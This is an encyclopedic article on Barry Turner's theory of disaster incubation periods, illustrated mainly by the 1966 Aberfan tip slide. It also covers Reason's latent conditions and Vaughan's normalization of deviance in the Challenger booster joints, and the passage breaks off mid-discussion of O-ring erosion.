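# Incubation periods before sudden disasters in sociotechnical systems

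## What an incubation period is

In the study of disasters, an incubation period is the time before a disaster in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard build up, unnoticed or misunderstood. The British sociologist Barry Turner (1937–1995) gave the term this meaning in the 1970s. The collapse of a coal tip at Aberfan, a mining village in South Wales, illustrates his meaning. The colliery had been adding waste to the tip for eight years when, on 21 October 1966, the tip slid down the hillside within minutes onto a school and nearby houses, killing 116 children and 28 adults.

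Turner studied sociotechnical systems, such as collieries, railways and banks, in which people, organizations, rules and technology work and fail together. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023), a review of his place in safety research, reports that investigators before him mostly treated major accidents as unique or random, and so put their effort into response and little into prevention. Turner claimed that the years before a disaster have a structure that recurs in otherwise unrelated industries. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who later studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, considered this his real breakthrough, in a passage the review quotes.

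### Turner's definition of a disaster

*It takes hard work to create chaos!* (2022), a blog post on Turner's book *Man-Made Disasters*, reproduces his definition of a disaster, which differs from the everyday one. A disaster is an event, "concentrated in time and space", that threatens a society, or a fairly self-sufficient part of one, with major unwanted consequences because of the collapse of precautions that people had until then "culturally accepted as adequate".

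The time, the place and the harm are physical matters, but the last clause is about belief, which makes the definition cultural as well. Whether an event qualifies depends partly on what people thought was safe enough the day before. Road traffic killed far more people in Britain in 1966 than the slide at Aberfan did, but those deaths were scattered across the country and the year, and they didn't change people's idea of how dangerous roads are. The Aberfan slide overturned the belief that a colliery could safely go on tipping waste above a village in the usual way. Surprise is therefore part of the definition. Turner wrote that a man-made disaster is distinguished by the recognition of "some critical divergence between those assumptions and the 'true' state of affairs".

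The disaster that follows an incubation period need not be an explosion or a physical collapse. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) applies Turner's ideas to the failures of Barings Bank and the energy company Enron, where the damage was financial.

### The six stages

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three British disasters. The first was Aberfan. In the second, at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton electrical transformer over an automatic level crossing, killing 11 people and injuring 45. The third was the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, which killed 50 people and injured 80. Turner drew a sequence of six stages from these inquiries.

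1. *Notionally normal starting point.* People share beliefs about the world and its hazards, and they follow the laws, codes and customs that go with those beliefs. At Summerland the evacuation procedures made no allowance for parents who would turn back into danger to look for their children, as many did, against the flow of the crowd.
2. *Incubation period.* Events at odds with those beliefs accumulate, and nobody sees them for what they are. The hauliers at Hixon worried that their load might draw an electric arc from the wires above the track, and did not consider that a vehicle so long and slow might still be on the rails when a train came. Turner called a worry of this sort a decoy: a lesser or different problem that draws attention away from the dangerous one.
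3. *Precipitating event.* Something happens that connects with the hidden chain of events and exposes it. Three boys who were smoking in a vacant part of Summerland accidentally started a fire, and the fire showed what two architects, one for the outside of the building and one for the inside, had produced by working without coordination.
4. *Onset.* The direct consequences follow at once, at a speed and over an area that vary from case to case. The Aberfan tip reached the school within minutes. At Summerland, according to *The mixed economy of ‘scientific governance’ in twentieth-century Britain*, a history of building research, the fire exposed an unanticipated speed at which burning cladding could take hold of large premises.
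5. *Rescue and salvage.* People change their understanding quickly and improvise, enough to deal with what is in front of them. At Aberfan miners came up from the colliery to dig for survivors in the school.
6. *Full cultural readjustment.* An inquiry reports, and beliefs and rules change to fit what it has found. Parliament responded to Aberfan with the Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act of 1969, which put the stability of colliery tips under statutory control.

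Turner used the word "notionally" in the first stage because he supposed that people believed the system was safe at the outset, not that it was safe and then decayed. This also explains how he could write that all three cases "had been incubating for a number of years" when the crossing at Hixon was a recent installation. What had been building up there must have been the assumptions and arrangements behind the crossing: how the railway designed such crossings, what it told hauliers about them, and what hauliers took to be the main danger of moving a tall load under electric wires. An incubation period can therefore begin before the machine or building that eventually fails is built.

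The precipitating event ends an incubation period at a definite time, but the beginning is a matter of judgment. Analysts have to decide when the first discrepant event occurred, and two careful analysts could differ by years.

### His sources and his method

Turner studied and worked in engineering before he took a degree in sociology in 1966, and he spent his early career on how factories organize production. For his doctoral thesis at the University of Exeter, *The Failure of Foresight* (1976), he read 84 official reports of accident inquiries, which, as Choo records, the British government had published over an eleven-year period.

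Turner analysed the documents using grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. The researcher labels each passage with a description of what is happening in it, compares the labels across cases, and merges or discards them until the remaining categories fit all the material. The categories therefore come from the documents and not from a hypothesis chosen in advance. This suited Turner because no theory of how disasters develop existed for him to test.

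Turner's 1976 article lists the features he found common to the three cases: rigid beliefs within institutions, decoys, neglect of complaints from outsiders, difficulties in handling information, strangers who made the hazard worse, failure to comply with regulations, and a tendency to play down danger as it emerged. "Strangers" are people who are on the site but do not belong to the organization that runs it, such as the boys and parents at Summerland and the transporter's crew on the railway crossing at Hixon. Some features were clearer in some cases than in others. Outsiders had foreseen the possibility of the accident at Aberfan and Hixon, and the breaches of safety regulations occurred at Hixon and Summerland.

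Public inquiries suited Turner's purpose because they collect the letters, memoranda and testimony of people who had never compared notes. As Turner saw, their drawback is that they turn an ill-structured problem, in which different people held half-connected facts for different reasons, into a well-structured one with recommendations. Because anyone who starts from the report sees the tidy version first, and because all 84 reports concern something that had already gone wrong, the method is open to the charge of hindsight.

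*Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on the full set of reports. Few people cited it for years, and Vaughan described a cult following that spread the book by word of mouth. Turner died in 1995 while preparing a revision, and his colleague Nick Pidgeon completed the second edition, published in 1997 under both names. Pidgeon wrote the preface and a new eleventh chapter, starting from Turner's notes. The chapter covers later work on safety culture and on high-reliability organizations (those that run hazardous operations with very few accidents). The six-stage model did not change. Bills and colleagues find that Turner became better known after this edition.

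### Accidents, disasters and latent conditions

Turner distinguished accidents from disasters by what led up to them, not by the number of dead. In 1978 he wrote that if someone recognizes a warning but responds badly, and nothing else is wrong, the result is more likely to be an accident. Before a disaster, so many predisposing factors have accumulated that "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". If the boys at Summerland had not been smoking, for example, another small flame could still have set the building on fire.

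Turner thought individuals seldom cause disasters by themselves, because one person's mistake usually stays small unless it has time and the resources of a large organization to grow. He argued that hierarchies exist to amplify decisions, turning an instruction near the top into the coordinated work of hundreds of people below. They amplify mistakes near the top in the same way. If a design office adopts a wrong assumption about how long vehicles take to clear a crossing, its engineers will build that assumption, competently and on schedule, into every crossing they install. Turner called the result an "anti-task", an undesired outcome that the organization produces in an orderly way. He thought it very unlikely that random errors alone could add up to a large disaster.

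Turner restricted the incubation network, his name for the chains of events that lead up to a disaster, to events that conflict with accepted beliefs and that people do not perceive or misperceive. Read strictly, this excludes a danger that someone understood and chose to risk. Chris Ansell's short survey *Disaster Incubation* reads the term more loosely, allowing that the accumulating factors may be in plain view in a setting of neglect or fatalism. Turner's own book gives some support to the looser reading. In passages that Bills and colleagues reproduce, he observed that powerful groups can specify which hazards they will recognize, and that others may dispute the official version. A hazard can therefore go officially unrecognized while some people see it clearly. The looser reading is more useful for comparing explanations, because whether anyone knowingly ran the risk should depend on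 evidence, and the strict reading rules it out by definition.

Engineers and safety managers now tend to use the vocabulary of the psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures, which are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time until something local triggers it. Pilots, train drivers and control-room staff commit active failures, while latent failures come mostly from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. The crew of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the bow doors open when it sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987, but the ship was already undermanned and under pressure to keep to the timetable. Reason later used the wider term latent conditions for any weakness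 in design, rules or organization that does no harm until something else sets it off. He compared these conditions to pathogens that live in a body without causing illness until some outside stress arrives.

Reason's evidence came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes, more than two per event. At least 92 per cent of the causes were man-made, and operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. These were reportable events at power stations, not disasters, so the figures show where faults in a well-defended industry tend to begin but not whether such faults lead to catastrophe. Reason called his idea "far from being a workable theory" and said it would fail if people could identify latent failures only by looking back from a particular accident.

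Reason and Turner each acknowledged the other, and in 2000 Pidgeon and O'Leary's *Man-made disasters* referred to an "incubation of latent errors and events", as though Reason's latent conditions and Turner's incubation period were the same idea. They overlap, but a latent condition is a weakness, while an incubation period is a stretch of time in which people's beliefs diverge from the facts. A shipping line's shortage of crew is a latent condition even if the company knows about it. On Turner's strict terms, the shortage becomes part of a disaster's incubation only if the company misjudges what it could lead to.

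### Precursors, near misses and the acute phase

A disaster that is building up may give early signs. A precursor is an earlier event that contains part of the causal chain of a possible disaster. Earlier slides at other colliery tips were precursors of the 1966 Aberfan disaster. (Reason uses the word differently, for states such as haste or ignorance of the system that make unsafe acts likely.) A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a last defence held. A slow lorry clearing a crossing seconds ahead of a train is a near miss. The driver may well remember it as a successful crossing, which is one reason people learn less from near misses than they could.

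The acute phase is the short period in which the disaster causes harm. It begins with Turner's onset and can last for minutes, as at Aberfan, or months, as in the financial crisis of 2008. By then hardly anyone doubts that something is wrong, but most means of preventing the harm are gone. During the incubation period there is still time to act, but people do not agree that they need to.

Researchers disagree about why people fail to act before a disaster and whether they could have prevented it. Turner thought people did not recognize the warnings they had. Vaughan concluded from Challenger that engineers and managers saw the warnings and gradually came to accept them. There is evidence that before the 2008 financial crisis some people knew of the danger and others with more power overrode them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow held that in certain technologies small failures combine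 in ways that nobody can foresee. According to Bills and colleagues, Turner considered major disasters foreseeable and preventable, while Perrow considered the rare "system accidents" neither. Turner was more guarded than that, and wrote that there are limits to anyone's ability to prevent disaster. The disagreement matters a great deal in practice because colliery managers who cannot recognize a warning need different help from managers who understood it and kept tipping waste. If there was no warning to recognize, the only remedy left may be to tip the waste somewhere else.

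## The view that warnings go unrecognized

Turner's account of the incubation period starts from the fact that nobody in an organization can attend to everything. The American social scientist Herbert Simon had argued that decision-makers work with a simplified picture of their situation because the full one would overwhelm them. Turner added that people who work together have to share the simplification. A colliery or a railway coordinates hundreds of people by getting them to ignore the same considerations. Neither its mechanical engineers nor its planners ask about geology, which is partly why their decisions fit together. This is usually harmless, but if a hazard grows in the neglected area, the people with the authority to act will not be looking there, because they learned not to when they learned their jobs.

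On this view, a warning can fail even if nobody suppresses or disbelieves it. People recognize an event as a warning when it belongs to a category they already treat as dangerous. Someone who finds a frayed winding rope at a colliery knows what it means and whom to tell. Men who find a hollow in a heap of waste may talk about it and even do something about it, but they will treat it as a nuisance to the crane rather than a danger. Pidgeon held the same view, and Pidgeon and O'Leary describe a "collective failure of organizational intelligence" in which each person may be reasoning quite well from what the organization has taught them.

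This claim is stronger than the claim that people were careless. If Turner is right, competent and well-meaning staff can miss a hazard for years and be astonished when it strikes. His view also implies that they will respond promptly to problems that fit their categories, even while the dangerous one develops.

Turner sorted the reasons events go unnoticed or misunderstood into four groups: wrong assumptions, trouble handling information, precautions so out of date that nobody notices a breach, and reluctance to fear the worst. Aberfan, one of the three cases he built the theory from, provides evidence for all four, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

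### The tips above Aberfan

By 1966 the Merthyr Vale colliery had built seven tips on the mountain west of the village, holding about 2.6 million cubic yards of waste. The mountain is sandstone with thin layers that water cannot pass through, so rain that soaks in near the top comes out lower down as springs. *Tipping point* (Nield, 2016) describes how the colliery built one tip after another over this water without draining it. Tip 4, begun in 1933, covered the source of a stream, Tip 5 covered a spring, and Tip 7, begun in 1958, grew over both a stream and a spring.

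Water can make a heap of this kind flow almost like a liquid. Friction between the pieces of loosely tipped waste holds the heap up. When water fills the gaps between them and comes under pressure, it carries part of the weight, so the pieces press less hard on one another and the friction falls. If part of the heap then slips, the load passes suddenly to the trapped water, the remaining friction almost disappears, and the heap flows. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) reports that Alan Bishop, the professor of soil mechanics who led the scientific investigation, explained the disaster this way. In the Welsh Office's *A Selection of Technical Reports Submitted to The Aberfan Tribunal* (1969), Bishop and his colleagues wrote that several factors had contributed, each of which could have caused a slip by itself, though not necessarily a disastrous one.

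The record of what people at the colliery knew, and when they knew it, comes mainly from the Tribunal of Inquiry under the judge Edmund Davies, which heard witnesses for 76 days and reported in August 1967.

### Wrong assumptions about a heap of waste

Tip 7 rose about 200 feet from toe to crest. Bishop's team compared its size with that of the country's major road and reservoir embankments, but found that its shape and construction stages were poorly documented and that nobody had measured the water pressure inside it. Nobody would have built a reservoir bank of that size without a survey and drains. The colliery put a crane and a gang of men on the tip because its managers saw it as rubbish and considered only where to find room for it.

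The colliery opened Tip 6 in 1956 and abandoned it after a neighbouring farmer wrote that the Coal Board was tipping on land it did not own. The Board hurriedly ordered a survey of its property boundaries. Ronald Lewis, the group manager, and Joseph Baker, the group mechanical engineer, then walked up the mountain to choose a site for Tip 7. According to Nield, neither had any training in tip design, civil engineering or geology, and they took no map. They chose ground just below Tip 4, part of which had slid down the mountain in 1944. As the new tip grew, it would cross the debris of that slide and the watercourse that had caused it. They set no limit on the tip's spread for the colliery engineer who had to supervise it.

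In a passage that Petley reproduces, the Tribunal found that the geological map would have shown Lewis and Baker a line of springs, that the Ordnance Survey map would have shown them the watercourses, and that they should have seen from the ground itself how little of it was suitable. The chairman asked David Jones, one of the tipping gang, whether a lawyer out for a country walk could have failed to see the stream and the place of the spring before Tip 7 covered them, and Jones answered that the lawyer could not have. *Aberfan remembered* (Single Aspect, 2016), a blog post that collects numbered paragraphs of the report, reprints the exchange. Within two days of the disaster, Lord Robens, the chairman of the Coal Board, had told a television reporter that it was impossible to know of a spring in the heart of the tip. The Tribunal criticized him severely for this, according to a post on the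 American Geophysical Union's blog site (AGU, 2016).

Robens was wrong, but his error barely weakens Turner's theory. Lewis and Baker could hardly have missed a stream that any walker would see, but they seem not to have realized that a stream mattered to a tip.

Engineers in South Wales had discussed that idea a generation earlier. In March 1927, Professor George Knox read a paper in Cardiff on landslides in the South Wales valleys, and it aroused great interest. Bishop's team thought his mechanics inadequate by later standards but agreed that water was the overriding cause and drainage the most generally effective remedy. In the discussion of the paper, speakers hoped that mining engineers would look more carefully at "so-called suitable ground" before tipping on it. But mining engineers dealt with what happened underground, and the Tribunal thought that asking them about tips was "like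 moles being asked about the habits of birds" (quoted in Johnes, *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster*).

### Tailings as a decoy, and the neighbours' complaints

A decoy leads people to believe that the danger lies somewhere else, which is one of the wrong assumptions Turner describes. At Aberfan the decoy was tailings, the very fine waste from the coal-cleaning plant, which becomes a slurry when wet. The colliery began putting tailings on Tip 7 in February 1962. Black, greasy floodwater had been running into the Pantglas district, where the schools stood, since the 1950s, and slurry from the tip looked like a worsening of the same problem.

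Officials of Merthyr Tydfil council repeatedly wrote to the Coal Board about the danger from tipping at Aberfan. *David Gibson-Watt* (Gibson-Watt, 1967), the text of a speech in the Commons debate on the Tribunal's report, traces the council's complaints back to July 1959. In 1963 the deputy borough engineer sent several letters under the heading "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". Someone at the Coal Board appears to have agreed. CHISE's *Aberfan disaster*, an online copy of an encyclopaedia article, quotes a letter whose writer did not want to continue tipping on the mountainside for more than another six to eight weeks, because the slurry there was "likely to be a source of danger to Pantglas School". The writer speaks for the people doing the tipping, so was probably a Coal Board official.

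The colliery reduced its disposal of tailings and ended it early in 1965. That May, according to the same article, the Board's area mechanical engineer reported to his divisional chief that tailings disposal had ceased and that "otherwise the tip remains stable". He took the complaint to be about tailings, so once disposal stopped he saw nothing left to worry about.

Tailings were not the main danger. They made up about 30,000 of the 297,000 cubic yards in Tip 7, and Nield writes that the tip could have failed without them, although they affected what the material was like when it reached the village. Bishop's team gave fairly strong evidence that tailings weren't needed by comparing Aberfan with the two big flow slides before it, at Cilfynydd in 1939 and from Tip 4 in 1944, neither of which involved tailings of this type. Both tips were loosely dumped waste on wet hillsides. The colliery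 kept adding ordinary waste to Tip 7 until the day before it fell.

The decoy misled people on both sides. The council's letters of 1963 were about slurry running down the hill, and an official who read them literally could believe he had answered them. But some local people had seen the larger danger. In 1964 the *Merthyr Express* reported that a Mrs Williams had complained in the town's planning committee, "If the tip moved it could threaten the whole school."

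Turner noticed in all his early cases that when outsiders complained, organizations assumed their own staff understood the hazard better. Outsiders often shared the assumption. Gibson-Watt cited a layman who had felt unable to argue with a man who "knew more of the pits". Deferring to the Coal Board's engineers would have been sensible on most coal mining matters, but they had no expertise in tips, and neither they nor the layman seem to have realized it.

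The Board did stop the tailings, so Gibson-Watt exaggerated a little when he told the Commons that it "turned a deaf ear" to all these complaints. In early 1965 it also agreed with the council to deal with the blocked pipes and ditches that were causing the flooding, but by October 1966 it had done nothing about them. Its officials took the complaints to be about drainage and slurry, and treated them as no more urgent than other drainage problems.

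### Information in separate hands

Turner used the phrase "variable disjunction of information" for a situation in which several parties deal with the same problem but hold different facts about it, and combining those facts takes more effort than anyone thinks worthwhile. The earlier slides in the Taff valley were a clear example, at least at first.

At 1.40 p.m. on 5 December 1939, after heavy rain, a tip slid at Cilfynydd, about five miles down the valley from Aberfan. About 180,000 tons of waste travelled 1,430 feet, burying nearly 200 yards of the main road between Cardiff and Merthyr, filling a stretch of canal and damming the River Taff to a depth of 15 feet. Nobody died, which the Tribunal found remarkable given the usual traffic. Press reports mentioned an "ominous move" of the tip the day before. Bishop's team judged this slide the nearest parallel to Aberfan in speed and destructive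 effect, and wrote that it could have caused a similar disaster if there had been houses in its path.

In the same month an engineer at Powell Duffryn, which owned the colliery, wrote an illustrated memorandum called "The Sliding of Colliery Rubbish Tips". In a passage that Petley quotes, the Tribunal called it full of common sense and thought the 1966 disaster would probably not have happened if people had heeded its warnings. One of the company's chief engineers gave a copy to his son, Clifford Jones. After the state took over the mines in 1947, Jones became Divisional Mechanical Engineer of the Coal Board's South Western Division, which was responsible for Aberfan. The memorandum lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965.

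Other people also knew about the slide at Cilfynydd, the nearest precursor to Tip 7. A textbook for mining engineers described it in 1963. Bishop, the man best able to explain why Tip 7 was dangerous, had visited the site briefly in 1940 and wrote that it "left a lasting impression", but he had no reason to be looking at Merthyr Vale.

Tip 4 at Aberfan gave way in the autumn of 1944 (Petley and Nield date the slide to 27 October, Bishop's team to 21 November). The waste ran about half a kilometre down the mountain. The Attorney-General told the Tribunal at its opening that it stopped within 500 feet of the village, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Warning Slides Before Welsh Disaster*. Hardly anyone outside the district learned of the slide, and Nield finds that nobody at the Coal Board's headquarters did.

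Scattered information explains much of the story up to this point, but less of what happened in 1963, when Tip 7 itself slipped. That November W. R. King, the secretary of the miners' union lodge, saw a hole 80 to 90 yards wide reaching two-thirds of the way up the tip, as if somebody had scooped out the middle with a huge shovel. The base of the tip had run forward. The colliery knew about the hole, since it filled it with more waste, which the Tribunal described as the action most likely to cause a further slide. Over the next three years the top of the tip advanced only about eight feet, while the toe kept moving downhill.

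The Coal Board maintained until the 66th day of the hearings that this had been a run of tailings off the surface and not a slide. Its own expert witness, Professor Nash, then agreed that an aerial photograph showed a large mass of the tip had slipped, and that any proper investigation would have noticed the results. The Board's position may have been a legal defence rather than a sincere belief, since one of its experts admitted under cross-examination that its advisers had concluded before the inquiry began that the Board was to blame. But the colliery's actions at the time fit the mistaken belief. After the slide it cut back the tailings and carried on with ordinary waste, which is a reasonable response to a run of tailings but a very bad one to a slip in the body of the tip.

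In 1965 a tip gave way at Tymawr, another South Wales colliery, and a memorandum of 12 April asked for an inspection of tips. Bishop's team estimated that the 1963 slide at Aberfan had probably involved far more material, but that slide had prompted no general inspection because the Board believed there had been no slide. The reply to the 1965 request was that Tip 7 remained stable.

### Rules made for other accidents

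Turner's third group of reasons concerns outdated precautions. Rules written for earlier hazards remain in force, people stop taking some of them seriously, and an important violation goes unnoticed among many minor ones.

The reporting rule at Aberfan was out of date. According to Nield, the Coal Board's regulations did not require anyone to report the slide of 1944, because it had injured nobody who was working at the mine. The Tribunal's chairman observed that by this criterion the colliery wouldn't have had to report the disaster of 1966 either. The rule reflected how people had always died in collieries, at work and mostly underground. But the slide happened more than two years before the Coal Board took over the mines, so even under a better rule, a record of it would have had to pass from a private company to a nationalized one.

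Beyond this the case fits the group poorly, because there were so few rules to breach. The Tribunal called the total absence of a tipping policy the basic cause of the disaster. It found no legislation on the safety of tips in any country except South Africa and part of West Germany, and neither the law nor the mines inspectorate had given the Board any guidance. Tip 7 did break what procedures the Board had for choosing sites, because part of it stood on ground where springs rose, and nobody acted on the breach. But the rules mostly did not cover tips, and in 1966 nobody had a list of them. Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal* records that information on all the Coal Board's tips was first compiled after the inquiry.

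### Reluctance to fear the worst

By the summer of 1966 Tip 7 was moving visibly. Two witnesses, who had judged its movement by eye against a dead tree on the mountainside, testified that the toe came downhill 20 to 30 feet in the last six months. In the last three or four months the top often sank up to four feet, and a few times 10 to 12 feet.

Turner argued that people tend to choose the milder reading of ambiguous evidence of danger, and that each person who plays the danger down makes it harder for the next to raise it. Almost every witness denied having imagined that a slide could reach the village. One of them, Geoffrey Morgan, conceded that once a large tip on a mountainside slips, nobody can predict how far it will go. He therefore knew enough to infer that the village was in danger, but by his own account had not done so. The Tribunal concluded, however, that men at the colliery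 had probably doubted the tip's stability for some weeks, with ample grounds, and that the manager could still have averted the disaster by alerting someone above him.

The last morning is the best evidence that they had not connected the tip's movement with the school. The sequence comes from Nield and from Petley's *The Aberfan Disaster* (2016), which both draw on testimony to the Tribunal.

- *About 7.30.* The tipping gang reached the top of Tip 7, above the mist that filled the valley. Gwyn Brown, the crane driver, and David Jones found that the crane's rails had fallen into a hollow about three metres deep. They had no telephone, because managers had taken it away after a series of cable thefts, so Jones set off down the mountain.
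- *At the colliery.* Jones found Leslie Davies, the man in charge of the gang, who told the colliery engineer, Vivian Thomas. Thomas ordered tipping to stop, sent men with cutting gear to remove the overhanging rails, and said he would come up on Monday to find a new tipping place.
- *About 9.00.* Davies and Jones got back with the cutters. The hollow was now twice as deep. Davies told Brown to move the crane further back, and the men first went to their cabin for tea.
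- *Shortly afterwards.* Brown, who had stayed at the edge, saw the bottom of the hollow start to rise, slowly and then very fast, and turn into a wave that went down into the mist.
- *9.15.* The slide had destroyed a farmhouse and cottages on the mountainside, 18 houses in the village and the junior school, where the children had just gone into class.

About 140,000 cubic yards (roughly 107,000 cubic metres) of waste came down. Some accounts give smaller figures, which seem to cover only the roughly 50,000 cubic yards that crossed the old canal and railway embankment into the village.

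Within an hour and a half that morning, the gang had reported the trouble, and the engineer had stopped work, sent equipment and made a plan. These steps dealt with the crane, the rails and the next week's tipping, but not with the people below. The lack of a telephone delayed the report, but an earlier call would have given the same engineer the same information. The hollow, at three metres, was also about as deep as the worst of the sinkings in the previous months, none of which had led to anything. This history would fit an explanation in which people grow used to a danger as well as one in which they never see it. But the men on the tip were relying on their own judgement for their safety when they went in for tea beside a hollow that had doubled in depth in under two hours, which counts in favour of Turner's view.

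### Whose knowledge counted

Turner's view that nobody recognized the danger is true of Aberfan only if "nobody" means the people who ran the tip. Mrs Williams had identified the hazard and the likely victims two years before the disaster. The council's engineers had identified the school as being at risk, though they didn't have the mechanism quite right. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Danger Known*, published at the time, the Tribunal heard at the start of the inquiry that a local council had known of a danger of a slip more than 20 years earlier. The union's lodge secretary had looked into the hole. None of these people could order the tipping to stop.

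The incubation period is hard to describe as a shared blind spot, because ignorance at Aberfan was concentrated among the people with authority. If the Board's staff had accepted what the neighbours were telling them, they would have had to find, survey and drain another site. If they went on believing the tip was stable, the risk fell mainly on a village whose complaints they were free to set aside. Trouble in handling information cannot explain this, because the council's letters reached the right organization with the school in the heading.

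Turner's remark that powerful groups can specify which hazards they will recognize partly answers this difficulty. It implies that the shared beliefs people contradict at their peril are those on which the organization acts, rather than the average opinion of everyone near the hazard, and that rank determines whose beliefs those are. An outsider's knowledge becomes the organization's knowledge only when someone inside, with enough standing, accepts it. Turner also points out that hierarchies amplify mistakes made near the top. The organization acted on Lewis and Baker's assumption that any convenient ground would do, laying a track, installing a crane and tipping 297,000 cubic yards of waste. Mrs Williams's warning that the tip might move resulted in a paragraph in the local paper.

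The reply rescues the theory, but if power helps determine what an organization recognizes, then failure to recognize a hazard is partly a product of interests and not only of limited attention. Someone who has been told of a danger and has the power not to take the warning seriously is in a different moral position from someone who never heard of it, even if both sincerely believe that all is well. The Tribunal tried to acknowledge both the blame and the sincerity. It wrote of a "failure to heed clear warnings" and blamed the Coal Board, but it also described the people responsible as decent men led astray by foolishness or ignorance.

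Pidgeon and O'Leary separate the two elements in explaining why organizations learn so little from disasters, naming information difficulties as one barrier and blame and organizational politics as another. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. At Aberfan, a proper survey, a reporting rule that covered near misses and a circulated memorandum would have dealt with most of the information difficulties, but they would not have obliged the Coal Board to answer a councillor.

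The aftermath suggests that the political barrier was the harder of the two to overcome. The Tribunal named nine Coal Board employees as bearing some responsibility, but according to Petley the Board dismissed or demoted no one. The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* recounts that W. V. Sheppard, the Board's Director of Production, was promoted to the main Board even though the Tribunal had severely criticized him for his ignorance of tip stability. The other tips still stood above the village, and officials assured the villagers that these were safe. The villagers did not believe them, and this time, as Times Higher Education describes, they could cite the Tribunal's report, which stated that one of the remaining tips had a very low factor of safety. The tips were eventually removed, but the Coal Board and the Treasury both refused to pay the full cost,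 and £150,000 of it came from public donations to the disaster fund.

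## The view that warnings are seen and become accepted

Diane Vaughan argues that people may see the warnings before a disaster, study them competently and in the open, and come to accept them in the course of studying them. She calls this normalization of deviance, the process by which a departure from a safety standard becomes accepted because nothing bad has followed. She based her theory on the papers left by the people who dealt with the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They gave the fault a record number, inspected the damaged seals after each flight, measured the burns in thousandths of an inch, looked for causes and reported to a series of review boards, and the shuttle went on flying. The Coal Board, by contrast, kept no list of its tips, and nobody measured the water pressure inside the one that slid onto Aberfan.

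At NASA, the American space agency, the process repeated itself from one flight to the next.

1. *Anomaly.* After a flight, engineers find something the design did not allow for, such as a burn on a seal that hot gas should never touch.
2. *Analysis.* They look for a cause, run tests, and estimate how bad the damage could become.
3. *Redefinition as acceptable risk.* If the worst estimate is less than a test shows the seal can survive, they classify the damage as acceptable, and a formal review agrees.
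4. *Successful flight.* The shuttle comes back, and everyone takes its return as support for the analysis.
5. *New baseline.* Damage of that kind now counts as expected, and only something worse counts as an anomaly.

Warnings can become accepted without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Engineers mistakenly infer from a shuttle's safe return that their analysis was correct. The shuttle may have come back because they understand the seal or because they were lucky, and they cannot always tell which by inspecting it afterwards.

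### A joint that opened when it should have closed

The main record is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers. The Utah contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Where two cases met, two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, kept the burning gas in, and heat-resistant putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the pressure would push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, and if that ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would do the same.

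Thiokol's analysis predicted that pressure would close the joint more tightly. In 1977 engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened by up to 0.052 inch. Thiokol doubted that this mattered, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memoranda, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either. In 1979 Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers, and one told him that the gap was larger than any in its experience. Thiokol and Marshall were still disputing how far the joint opened in 1985, when they agreed to settle it by a "referee" test, which was unfinished at the time of the accident.

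In November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R. The 1 meant that failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and the R meant that the part had a backup. NASA recorded in the same entry that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. After further tests in 1982 Marshall accepted Ray's conclusion and removed the R. The joint then violated a programme rule that such systems must survive a single failure, so officials prepared a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

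Two NASA officials told the Commission's interviewers that the waiver was approved so that this flight could launch. Weeks denied it, and said people regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle programme, testified that he had expected the secondary ring to work unless the parts happened to fit together unusually badly. The official entry contained no such exception. Some of Thiokol's and Marshall's own tracking documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. The rating therefore changed on paper without changing what most of the managers believed. For the next three years they justified flying with burned primary rings partly by citing the secondary ring as a backup, although their own list no longer counted it as one.

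### Damage within limits

Hot gas first burned a primary O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. The burn was 0.053 inch deep, the worst ever found in a field joint (one assembled at the launch site). Nobody entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system or raised it at the top-level review before the next flight, and no field joint showed damage again for two years.

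In February 1984 the tenth mission returned with burns in a field joint and in the joint at a booster's nozzle. This time Thiokol's engineers analysed the problem. They believed that gas was jetting through small holes in the putty and striking the ring, and they calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inch missing had held at about three times the motor's pressure. Marshall therefore recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". The margin between the predicted worst case and the tested limit was about 5 per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, because he compared the worst burn so far with a later test in which a ring survived a cut of 0.125 inch.

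Before each launch, crews pumped gas between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the gas back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure, but this made more holes in the putty. Up to the ninth flight, inspectors had found one damaged field joint. Once the higher pressure became standard, more than half the missions had damage in a field joint. At the nozzle, the share of flights with damage went from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88 as the pressure rose. The engineers understood this. When a commissioner put the figures to Brian Russell of Thiokol, he answered, "We realized that." They had an explanation for the damage and a limit to its depth, and they judged a ring that might not seal to be the greater danger.

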